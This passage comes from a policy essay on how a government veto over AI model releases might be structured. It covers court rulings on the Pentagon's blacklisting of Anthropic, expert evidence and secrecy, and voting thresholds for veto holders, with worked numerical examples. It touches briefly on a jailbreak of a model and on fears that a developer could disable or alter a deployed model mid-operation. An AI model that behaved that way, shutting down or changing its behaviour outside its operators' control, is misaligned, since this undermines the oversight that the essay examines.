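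This kind of review also does almost nothing when officials fail to act on a danger. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) the Supreme Court held that judges should normally not review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. If officials had read Amazon's report on Fable and ignored it, a hospital that feared an attack would have had little chance of getting a court to make them act.

### Two rulings on one blacklist

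Anthropic had been willing to sue the government three months earlier, after its talks with the Pentagon collapsed. The Pentagon wanted Claude, Anthropic's main family of models, to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow two of them, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The Pentagon then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the military to spying or sabotage.

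Anthropic's litigation is good evidence of how a judge can test an official's stated reasons, but only indirect evidence about a veto over releases, because the measures it challenged were mainly decisions about whom the government buys from. Anthropic sued in San Francisco on 9 March, and on 26 March Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction after concluding that the measures were probably unlawful retaliation. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means. She issued her final ruling on 27 August in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

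Lin found that the government's entire justification was a four-page memo, which officials had written after two of the three actions it defended. Their main fear in the memo was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Two Anthropic executives swore that the company cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government produced no evidence against them and gave up the claim. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and argued instead that it could not trust the company.

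Lin then compared that explanation with what officials had done. Days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude under a law meant for products essential to national defence. After the ban, the Pentagon kept negotiating and told the company that the two sides were "very close". Neither action fits a real fear of sabotage. She ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a warning and a chance to reply without showing that the matter was urgent. She noted that a warning would have let Anthropic correct the misunderstanding about its technology.

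Lin did this without a laboratory, using sworn statements from both sides and her power to make officials produce their records. In June, a court could have used the same procedure to make the government produce the results of its own tests of Fable, which an official mentioned to Axios but did not disclose. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, thought Lin gave too little weight to the military's worries about a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he agreed with her that "national security cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review".

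Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law. Anthropic challenged that designation directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused on 8 April to suspend it. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military purchasing during an armed conflict.

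On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one and rejected the retaliation claim, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had raised the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

The government had argued that the two designations were distinct actions, as MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reported, so both rulings can formally stand. But the two courts disagreed about why the same officials had acted against the same company within a few days. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects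 the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. That is a small sample, and the court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

A law that gives judges a role in an AI veto should send every case to one court. It should also specify how strong the government's evidence must be, so that the outcome depends less on how much a particular judge defers to the military.

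### Experts, secrets and delay

Lin's technical question was easy because the government stopped contesting it. It is much harder to determine whether Amazon's jailbreak gave attackers something new, and most judges have no staff who could test it. Federal rules let a judge appoint an independent expert, but this can be slow. In the 1990s, Judge Sam Pointer appointed four scientists to assess whether silicone breast implants caused disease, and they took about two years to report.

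In an emergency, the court would need experts it had already chosen, who had security clearances and earlier test results for each major model. An order would also have to let those experts keep their access to the model. Lutnick's order cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body that was evaluating the two models at the time.

Congress could assign the cases to a specialist panel, as it did for surveillance. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has eleven trial judges from around the country, who serve terms of up to seven years and take turns on duty in Washington. Judges who saw every AI case would learn which questions to ask. They would also hear repeatedly from the same few officials, and might come to see the risks as those officials do. Rotating the judges and hearing from the developer's lawyers would limit this.

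Secret evidence makes deference more likely. At the hearing in May, Katsas and another judge, Neomi Rao, questioned whether they could legally second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the government's lawyer said the Pentagon had skipped a milder measure because it had to act quickly. Lin had an advantage because the government had filed its whole record in public. In a dispute over a dangerous model, the main evidence might be a classified test by the National Security Agency. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out that in June the government did not even publish its order.

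The usual answer is to let lawyers with security clearances read the evidence on the company's behalf. *The Progressive*'s lawyers did this in 1979, but they could not discuss what they read with their clients. An AI company's lawyers would likewise be unable to discuss the evidence with its engineers, who are the people most likely to spot a mistake in a test. Some of those engineers would need clearances too, well in advance. Anthropic had to go through 18 months of vetting before the Pentagon cleared it to support top secret projects.

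Delay is the hardest objection to answer, because even Lin's quick injunction took 17 days. If Anthropic had sued on the evening of 12 June and a judge had moved at the same speed, it would have won an injunction on 29 June, one day before Commerce lifted the controls. The Washington court took 200 days to decide the parallel case, although it had agreed to expedite it. A restraining order could have come sooner, but the judge would have had to reject the government's security claim after a day or two of reading.

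A confirmation deadline deals with delay better than faster lawsuits would, because the official needs the ruling and so has a reason to produce the evidence quickly. A judge with only a week may approve whatever the government files, so two weeks, the limit for a restraining order without a hearing, may be more realistic. A halt on a hosted model should lapse if the judge has not ruled by then. If a developer is about to publish a model's weights, the halt should continue until the judge rules, and the judge should be required to rule quickly.

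## How many people should have to agree?

A law that makes a judge confirm an emergency order gives two people a say, one after the other. A law could also give the veto to several holders at once, and would then have to specify whether any one of them can halt a model or whether most or all must agree. Requiring more of them to agree reduces the chance of halting a safe model by mistake but raises the chance of letting a dangerous one through.

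### Mixed reviews

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways of screening projects when the people judging them make mistakes. In a polyarchy, a project goes ahead if either of two members approves it, while in a hierarchy both must approve. If each member independently approves a given project with probability p, the polyarchy accepts it with probability p(2 − p) and the hierarchy with probability p². The polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones.

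The two organisations decide differently only on projects that one member supports and the other opposes. The polyarchy is better if those projects are worth doing on average, and otherwise the hierarchy is better.

Requiring both members to agree on a veto has the opposite effect to requiring both to approve a project. With a two-member veto, a project needs only one supporter to go ahead, as in the polyarchy. If either member can veto alone, both must in effect approve the project, as in the hierarchy.

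Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended this to committees of any size and any voting threshold. Majority rule is best when members are equally likely to make either kind of mistake and the average project would break even. If the average project is worse than that, approval should take more votes. For an AI veto, this means fewer objections should be enough for a halt as dangerous models become more common or more harmful.

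There is some evidence that real committees behave this way. Felipe Csaszar tested *Architecture*'s predictions on mutual funds in 2012, as *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) mentions. Funds that needed more votes to buy a share made fewer bad purchases but missed more good ones.

### Three holders

Suppose three veto holders judge each new model independently. Each objects to a dangerous model with probability 0.8 and to a safe one with probability 0.1. Suppose also that 2% of models are dangerous, and that a missed danger does 1,000 units of harm and a false alarm does 10. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for frontier models.

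If a majority must object, the three holders stop a dangerous model when all three object (0.8³ = 0.512) or exactly two do (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384). They catch 89.6% of dangerous models and miss 10.4%. By the same method, they stop 2.8% of safe ones. The expected loss per model is 0.02 × 0.104 × 1,000 for missed dangers plus 0.98 × 0.028 × 10 for false alarms, or about 2.35. In the last column of the table, the loss from a missed danger is 10,000 instead of 1,000.

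| Who must object | Chance of stopping a dangerous model | Chance of stopping a safe model | Cost per model | Cost if a missed danger costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single holder | 0.8 | 0.1 | 4.98 | 40.98 |
| Any one of three | 0.992 | 0.271 | 2.82 | 4.26 |
| Two of three | 0.896 | 0.028 | 2.35 | 21.07 |
| All three | 0.512 | 0.001 | 9.77 | 97.61 |
| Nobody, because the law halts every model | 1 | 1 | 9.80 | 9.80 |

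Requiring all three holders to object is hardly better than halting every model, because they then miss almost half of the dangerous ones. The choice between letting any one holder halt a model and requiring a majority is much closer, and depends on how bad it is to miss a dangerous model.

Those two rules differ only when one holder objects and the other two look at the same model and see no problem. With these inputs, the chance that a model with one objection is dangerous is about 0.8%, lower than the 2% chance before anyone looked. If two holders object and one does not, the chance is about 22%.

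Halting on a 0.8% chance of danger is worthwhile if a missed danger costs more than about 124 times as much as a false alarm. If a false alarm cost a developer and its customers $50 million, for example, one objection should be enough to halt when the feared disaster would cost more than about $6.2 billion. The answer also depends on how common dangerous models are. At the original costs, raising their share from 2% to 2.5% would make the any-one rule cheaper than a majority rule.

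A legislature is unlikely to know these numbers well enough to choose between the two rules with confidence. Adding holders makes the choice easier. With five equally good and independent holders, letting any two halt a model gives a loss of 0.93 per model, or 2.14 if a missed danger counts as a loss of 10,000. Both figures are lower than those for any rule in the table.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) makes the general point that intermediate structures can achieve combinations of errors that neither extreme can, but only by consulting more people. Sah and Stiglitz's model includes that burden, which would be serious for a government with few experts. *Fallibility in Human Organizations* (Sah, 1991) adds that a perfectly reliable system built from fallible parts would need an infinite number of them.

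### When three holders are really one

These figures assume that the holders make their mistakes independently. If all three answer to one superior who tells them how to vote, they make the same mistakes, and every voting rule gives a loss of 4.98 per model, the same as a single holder. The loss could be far higher if the superior cares about something other than safety. If a president always protected a favoured developer's models, there would in effect be no veto over them, and the loss per model would be 20.

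A president who can dismiss commissioners at will could produce this result without giving any instructions. Veto holders who rely on the same evidence can also make the same mistake even if nobody pressures them. The two officers in a missile crew, for example, both act on the same message.

Shared misses and shared false alarms have different effects. Suppose all three holders rely on one laboratory's tests. If the tests don't reveal a danger, all three miss it, but each may still raise false alarms for reasons of their own. Extra holders then add false alarms without catching any more dangers, so the law should require all three to object. The table uses the original costs.

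| Who must object | All errors independent | Missed dangers shared | False alarms shared | Both shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 2.82 | 6.66 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| Two of three | 2.35 | 4.27 | 3.06 | 4.98 |
| All three | 9.77 | 4.01 | 10.74 | 4.98 |

The best rule is different in each of the first three columns, and in the last the rule makes no difference. Legislators should therefore find out where the holders would get their information before choosing a voting rule. Giving each holder a separate team of testers would probably help more than arguing over thresholds.

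A regulator might well use AI models to screen test results, but the models can make the same errors. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing computer code. Taking the majority answer from three samples of one model gave almost no improvement, because the model kept making the same mistakes. Combining models from different families worked better, but the correlation between their errors still averaged about 0.6, where 1 would mean that they always erred together.

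Shared errors also limit the benefit of adding members to a committee. By Li and Hai's formula, if each member catches 80% of dangers and the correlation is 0.6, majority rule would still miss about 14% of dangers however many members joined. The formula applies to officials as well as to language models if the officials' judgements have a common cause, but nobody has measured how often safety regulators err together.

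Li and Hai also found that about four-fifths of the total improvement came from setting the threshold according to how much harm each type of error would do, instead of always using a majority. The rest came from allowing for shared errors. A law that copied majority rule from other commissions would miss the larger gain.

### Waiting for the others

The formula also assumes that votes are instant. If a model is already in use, each day the holders take to assemble a quorum adds harm. In the first example, the loss per model is 0.46 lower under majority rule than under the any-one rule. That advantage disappears if waiting for the second vote lets a dangerous model do about 26 in harm, compared with 1,000 for a danger that is missed entirely. If the harm were 10 a day, a three-day wait would be enough to erase the advantage.

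Blockchain finance has the best records of how long different groups take to act in an emergency. Its lending and trading services run on software, and thieves can drain their funds within minutes, so many services give someone the power to pause them. In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) examined 52 emergency interventions whose timing they could verify. Small groups holding the necessary keys took a median of about 30 minutes to contain a theft. Appointed councils took 60 to 90 minutes, and votes open to a service's whole community took days or weeks.

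Councils had a 54% success rate in containing the damage, compared with 38% for the faster key-holders, although there were only nine council cases and the two groups may have faced different kinds of theft. Community votes had the highest success rate, 88%, but there were only five of them, and most were about recovering money after the theft. An hour's consultation among a few people may therefore do little harm, but a vote that takes weeks is too slow to stop a fast attack.

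Elem and Talmon's formula multiplies the time to containment by the rate of damage, then adds one amount for disruption and another for giving someone the power at all. The second amount applies even if no emergency ever happens, because people trust a service less when someone can switch it off. The disruption amount doesn't depend on how long the pause lasts, which may be reasonable for a pause of one or three hours. It would be wrong for AI models, since customers who can wait an hour may leave after 18 days.

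### Holders who adapt and bargain

People may also behave differently when the rule changes, in which case the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 would change too. A holder who can halt a model alone has reason to want stronger evidence before objecting than one whose objection needs a second vote.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg explain in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) that when several well-meaning people can each act alone, the group acts too often, because the person who most overestimates the benefit decides for everyone. Similarly, a group blocks things too often when any one member can block them. In their model, once four people have this power, each should act only if the benefit looks at least as large as the typical error in their own estimate. If several people can each halt a model alone, anyone considering it should ask why none of the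 others has done so.

But a veto holder who always defers when others stay silent is no use as an independent check. The FAA engineers who wanted to ground the 737 MAX before their managers did would have had to defer under such a rule. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay critical of the idea, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour conformity.

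None of these formulas includes bargaining or threats. Sah and Stiglitz assume that everyone in the organisation has the same goal and that only their judgements differ. The UN Security Council shows what can happen when goals differ. Each of its five permanent members can veto a resolution, and early on the Soviet Union often used its veto to block countries from joining the UN. The deadlock eased in 1955, when the UN admitted sixteen countries in a single deal that included several Soviet allies.

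If any one of three holders can halt a model, each can ask the developer for favours in return for not halting it, and a competitor that wants to hurt the developer needs to win over only one. If all three must agree to a halt, the developer can keep a dangerous model on sale by winning over one of them. Majority rule makes both kinds of influence harder, because either side needs two holders. This is a good reason to prefer a majority for long halts, which give holders the most bargaining power.

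### Different rules for halting, extending and lifting

Much of the difficulty goes away if the law uses different rules for different decisions. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026), a study of online organisations whose members vote on how their software runs, treats emergency authority as a set of separate choices: who acts, how many must sign, how long the measure lasts, who can revoke it and who reviews it afterwards. An AI law could let one holder halt a model, require several to extend the halt, and let a different body decide whether to lift it.

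The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) already splits the first two decisions. When its duty officer acts alone, the action must then go to the other commissioners for approval, and any single commissioner can force a review, according to the SEC rule published on FindLaw. Commissioners take turns as duty officer each week, normally excluding the chair.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission has a similar rule, also on FindLaw. When a quorum cannot meet, the most senior available commissioner may act after trying to reach the others by phone, and must report to them within one business day. Seniority starts with the chair, so this rule gives a president more influence than the SEC's rotation does.

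Under both rules, the action stands until the commission decides otherwise, even if the commissioners are deadlocked or slow. A halt on a hosted AI model should instead end after a few days unless enough veto holders vote to extend it.

A short halt is useful only if someone learns something during it or if waiting for a majority would let a dangerous model do harm. Suppose any one of the three holders can order a brief halt, two must agree to extend it, and briefly halting a safe model causes a loss of 1 instead of 10. If the holders vote again on the same evidence, the loss per model is 2.59, compared with 2.35 under a simple majority. The loss is higher because a lone objector can halt more safe models, while the second vote lets through the same dangerous ones as a simple majority would. The arrangement would still be better if a dangerous model would do more than about 13 units of harm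 while a majority was being gathered.

Suppose a separate laboratory tests the model during the halt and decides whether to extend it. The laboratory recognises 95% of dangerous models and wrongly confirms 5% of the alarms about safe ones, and its mistakes are independent of the holders'. The expected loss falls to 1.54. But if a missed danger counts as a loss of 10,000, the expected loss is 11.91, almost three times as much as when a lone objection stands permanently. This is because the laboratory clears one in twenty dangerous models.

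If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, the laboratory and a majority of the veto holders should both have to agree before a halt is lifted.

The number of votes needed for an extension should rise over time. A false alarm does more harm the longer it lasts, while the evidence for a real danger should get stronger. With five holders, two votes might be enough for the first extension and three for any later one. Each extension should also need new findings, because otherwise renewal can become a habit. Elem and Talmon cite Israel's general state of emergency, which the country has renewed repeatedly since 1948.

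The law would also have to stop the holders from taking turns. Five people who can each halt a model for ten days could keep it offline for fifty days without a vote. A limit of one halt for each set of facts, whoever orders it, would prevent this, much as *SEC v. Sloan* does for share suspensions.

The power to issue emergency orders should not expire, even though each order should. Balancer, a blockchain trading service, limited the time during which its older pools of money could be paused. When a thief attacked in November 2025, nobody could pause the pools whose time had run out. The team paused newer pools where it still could and contained the loss there, according to Elem and Talmon.

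The body that orders a halt should not be the one that decides whether to lift it. In June, the Commerce Department lifted its own controls on Anthropic's models after its own review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The FRONTIER Act would not separate these roles either.

Adding a second body helps only if it is likely to make different mistakes from the first, so a judge with independent testers would be better than another official who reads the same classified test results. The law could also let that judge lift a halt on a hosted model at any time, without waiting for the veto holders to vote.
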